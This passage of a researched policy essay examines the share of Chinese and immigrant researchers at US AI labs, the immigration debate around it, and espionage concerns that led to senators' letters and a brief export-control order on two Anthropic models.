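Human Progress' *High-Skilled Immigration Is Key to America’s Success*, a newsletter article that quotes Das's figures that half of the researchers are from China and 75% are immigrants, partly anticipates this problem. It supports ranking by pay on balance but warns that doing so would disadvantage people early in their careers. Its main argument relies on the economist Edward Glaeser's finding that talented people accomplish more when they work near one another. Most of the world's talent is born outside the United States, so a place like Silicon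 Valley can bring the best people together only if many of them immigrate.

Human Progress therefore wants as large a pool of skilled immigrants as possible, including people who have not yet proved themselves. It points out that Elon Musk could not have immigrated under a rule that admitted only proven geniuses, because his achievements came later. City Journal would admit the same number of people but choose them more carefully. Meta's list can't settle this disagreement, since it leaves out all the skilled immigrants who never became famous researchers.

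### Objections about culture and jobs

For the opposing case, City Journal interviewed Andrew Beck and Jeremy Carl of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. Neither would exclude every exceptional immigrant. Carl said that immigration of all types was too high for social cohesion. City Journal concedes that the foreign-born share of the population, about 15%, is historically high. Beck drew on the economist Vernon Smith to argue that markets depend on a culture and its institutions. He thinks Americans should adapt to the people and resources they have, as Western countries have done before, rather than "introduce a foreign factor". People who share this view often cite Fairchild, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, which led the early technology industry with almost entirely American workforces.

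City Journal replied that those companies had no serious foreign competitors, because Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and China were still recovering from war. China now awards nearly 80,000 doctorates a year in science and engineering, about twice as many as the United States. On culture, City Journal argued that its reforms would change who immigrates without increasing the total, and that educated immigrants had assimilated well in Silicon Valley. This argument is less convincing than the one about competition, because Carl objects to the current level of immigration and the reforms would keep it the same.

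In Congress, Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, raised a complaint about jobs. They wrote to Zuckerberg on 24 September 2025 about Meta's use of H-1B visas. Meta had received approval for 5,123 H-1B workers that fiscal year while laying off thousands of employees. The senators asked whether it had replaced Americans with visa holders, and how many it had hired at the lowest permitted wage level. They did not mention China or the list of 44. Metz and Tan later gave a figure of about 6,300 approvals for the year, perhaps because they counted renewals or used later data.

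Even if all 33 immigrants on the list had received new H-1B visas that year, they would have made up less than 1% of the senators' total. A shortage of leading AI researchers doesn't show that Meta also needed thousands of other foreign engineers, and the layoffs don't show that the Americans who lost their jobs could have worked in the new lab. Research on ordinary workers is more relevant, and City Journal cites mixed findings. A 2019 paper found that foreign workers in science and engineering had raised the average income of American-born workers in those fields by almost 5% between 2000 and 2015, while a 2017 paper found that the H-1B programme had pushed some Americans out of computer science.

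On 14 July, five days before Das's post, Catherine Thorbecke used an earlier version of the figure in her column *China Could Yet Trump the US in a Big Scramble for AI* (Thorbecke, 2025). She counted the 11 people in the June memo plus Ruoming Pang. Eight of the 12 had graduated from universities in mainland China. She presented this as a sign that Chinese education was producing advances America should envy. She urged Washington to attract more researchers from China and elsewhere instead of restricting immigration, and warned that Beijing might ask Chinese researchers to return, as it had asked workers in other fields where China had an advantage.

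A count of first degrees is useful in an argument about Chinese universities but less useful for immigration policy, because the country limit on green cards generally depends on where applicants were born rather than where they studied. City Journal gives the example of Ketan Khare, an Indian chemical engineer who avoided the long queue for applicants born in India because he was born in Kuwait.

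### Whether Meta's team was typical

A better basis for national policy is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute first published in 2020. As Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) explain in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, the institute sampled 675 authors whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. It recorded where each author had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work, and used the country of the first degree as a rough proxy for origin.

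Using the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin misses some people from China. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He was born and raised in China but earned his first degree at Berkeley, so this method would count him as American. Hu's count of Meta's list has the same weakness, so the two counts are at least comparable.

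The institute repeated the exercise with authors from NeurIPS 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang, Brookings and Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, each report some of the results:

| Share of sampled researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese first degree, all researchers | 29% | 47% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
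| Chinese first degree, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |

The tracker covers researchers, so the fairest comparison is with the 31 research scientists on Meta's list, 58% of whom had earned their first degrees in China. The national share was well below that, even after rising from 27% to 38%. But other US institutions also relied on researchers educated abroad. In 2019, only 31% of the sampled researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees in the United States. That figure supports City Journal's premise much more strongly than a list from one company does.

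The 2019 sample included exactly 100 Chinese-educated people at US institutions. When Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked them up again in 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

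This is good evidence against a mass return to China, but the sample was small and contained only people who were already publishing at a top conference in 2019, so it can't show what younger researchers have done since. The number who left may also understate the loss, because some of the ten became very influential. Yang Zhilin, for example, returned after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

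Sheehan and Zhuang are more worried about new arrivals. They give no figure for how many Chinese-educated researchers stayed in China in 2022, but the table allows an estimate of the share who worked in the United States. Chinese-educated researchers at US institutions made up about 16% of the whole sample in both 2019 (27% of 59%) and 2022 (38% of 42%). Over the same period, the Chinese-educated share of the sample rose from 29% to 47%, so the proportion of Chinese-educated researchers who worked in the United States fell from just over half to about a third.

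That doesn't prove that fewer people came, because the number of researchers may have grown, and pandemic travel restrictions probably kept some people at home. Human Progress offers more direct evidence of a later decline in foreign students generally. It reports that the State Department recorded 22% fewer student visas in May 2025 than a year earlier.

### The fear of espionage

A reader of the Human Progress article drew the opposite lesson, commenting that if half the team was Chinese, then China "knows all about what Meta is doing." In July 2025, Sohail and Neowin, which had described half the team as "Chinese nationals", had both predicted trouble in Washington. Sohail expected an investigation of Meta for security violations and thought someone might question Zuckerberg about the researchers. None of the three had evidence that anyone on the list had passed information to China.

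Concern about Chinese researchers in American labs predated the list. In April 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the company Gladstone AI, stated that a large fraction of leading researchers in those labs were Chinese nationals. It called insider threats a big problem and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was known to pressure people through family and financial ties.

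The best-documented case of an insider stealing AI secrets is Linwei Ding's. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips and data centres. Lyons (2026) adds in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that Ding advertised the stolen designs to investors in China. Lyons, a former CIA officer who helps companies counter espionage, thinks such cases are only a small part of the problem, because companies that discover a theft often don't disclose it, to protect their share price or their business in China.

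AI companies also have secrets that are unusually easy to carry. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a valuable training technique may take only a sentence or two to describe, and that researchers often take such knowledge with them when they change employers. A thief could steal a trained model itself by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up, though this is harder because the file is probably several terabytes in size.

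Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, connected these risks to the number of Chinese researchers. He told a House committee on 16 April 2026 that Chinese researchers in America had little choice but to comply with Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. He also said that a company's secrets were only as safe as its least trustworthy researcher.

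His estimate of how many people this affects is weak. He started from the 38% of top researchers at US institutions who had Chinese first degrees, then said that the "vast majority" were likely Chinese nationals. Mahmood's companion paper, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), explicitly infers nationality from education, saying that these researchers have Chinese degrees and are "therefore likely Chinese nationals". He gives no citizenship data. Many may still be Chinese citizens, partly because the country limit makes them wait so long for green cards, and immigrants usually need five years of permanent residence before they can apply for citizenship. But others have probably become US citizens.

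The law lets Beijing demand help from its citizens, but it does not show how often Beijing has done so or how often they have agreed. The law is also only part of the threat, since someone who has become American may still have parents in China whom officials could threaten.

In November 2025, Metz and Tan called these fears "not unfounded", but their example was a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. They didn't say the hacker was Chinese, and hiring restrictions would not have stopped an outsider. Matt Sheehan told them that the benefits of hiring and working with Chinese researchers far outweighed the risk of espionage. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that people saw the loss of this talent as "a real threat to US companies’ edge in AI".

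Their case rests partly on how much American companies already depend on these researchers. According to Metz and Tan, colleagues jokingly told new hires in Meta's AI division to learn two languages: Hack, the company's programming language, and Mandarin. Suspicion of these researchers also does harm. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, said he left the AI company Anthropic partly because its executives had publicly called China a security threat, but he went to Google, so the United States did not lose him.

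Neither Sheehan nor Toner quantified the possible damage from espionage, which matters because one stolen model could do far more damage than a typical theft. But excluding Chinese staff would not stop hackers or spies of other nationalities. In her Senate testimony five months later, Toner named insiders as one of several real threats, but also warned against basing policy on the idea that China's progress came only from theft.

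City Journal reached a similar position despite its enthusiasm for immigration. It called hiring certain Chinese nationals a "calculated risk" that might be worth taking, with enough screening and law enforcement support, because each hire would add to America's talent and reduce China's.

### Letters to nine companies and an order to one

On 29 April 2026, a week after Toner's testimony, Grassley and fellow Republican Jim Banks wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. The senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of them had access to model weights, and which jobs, if any, it barred them from holding. The Office of Senator Jim Banks published the standard letter in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

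Sohail's prediction that Zuckerberg would face questions had come true in a sense, but the senators didn't mention Das, the list of 44 or the makeup of Meta's team in their letter. They cited the Google conviction and an April 2025 report whose findings match Gladstone's, and they put the same questions to all nine companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement of the letters, *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*, doesn't mention the list either.

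The letter's question about staff was also narrower than its warning. The senators wrote that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people and that anyone with family or financial ties to the mainland is especially vulnerable, but a company could answer the question fully without counting a naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai. Yet Amazon would have to count Chinese citizens whose jobs have nothing to do with AI. The number of those citizens with access to model weights would be much more informative.

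The published letter set a deadline of 26 May, although Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* said 20 May. No company appears to have made its answers public. Meta's reply could supply the citizenship figures missing since Das's post, at least for the company as a whole.

In June the government restricted foreign nationals directly, but the dispute concerned Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to an August letter from five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026), the department cited a security concern that it did not disclose at the time and that was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so within hours it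 turned off both models for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too. The order applied to every foreign nationality and was unrelated to Meta's list. A similar order against Meta could have affected at most the 33 immigrants on that list, and probably far fewer, because US export rules do not treat citizens or green-card holders as foreign persons.

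AI companies still had reason to worry about their staff. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had considered barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models, but left the idea out of a June executive order because the industry objected. Just Security recommends screening employees according to the access they need. Most would need only basic checks, while the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face much closer scrutiny of their finances and foreign contacts. Defence contractors and chip companies already use similar plans. Chinese nationals would still face extra obstacles, because the licence exceptions for citizens of partner countries do not cover them.

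On 21 July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the government should do more to protect AI companies from foreign spies (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). The five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August. They supported action against real security risks but objected to sudden, unexplained restrictions, which they said could push customers towards Chinese models. They gave the administration 30 days to explain whether it would use export controls against foreign nationals in the United States and how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees who posed no security risk.
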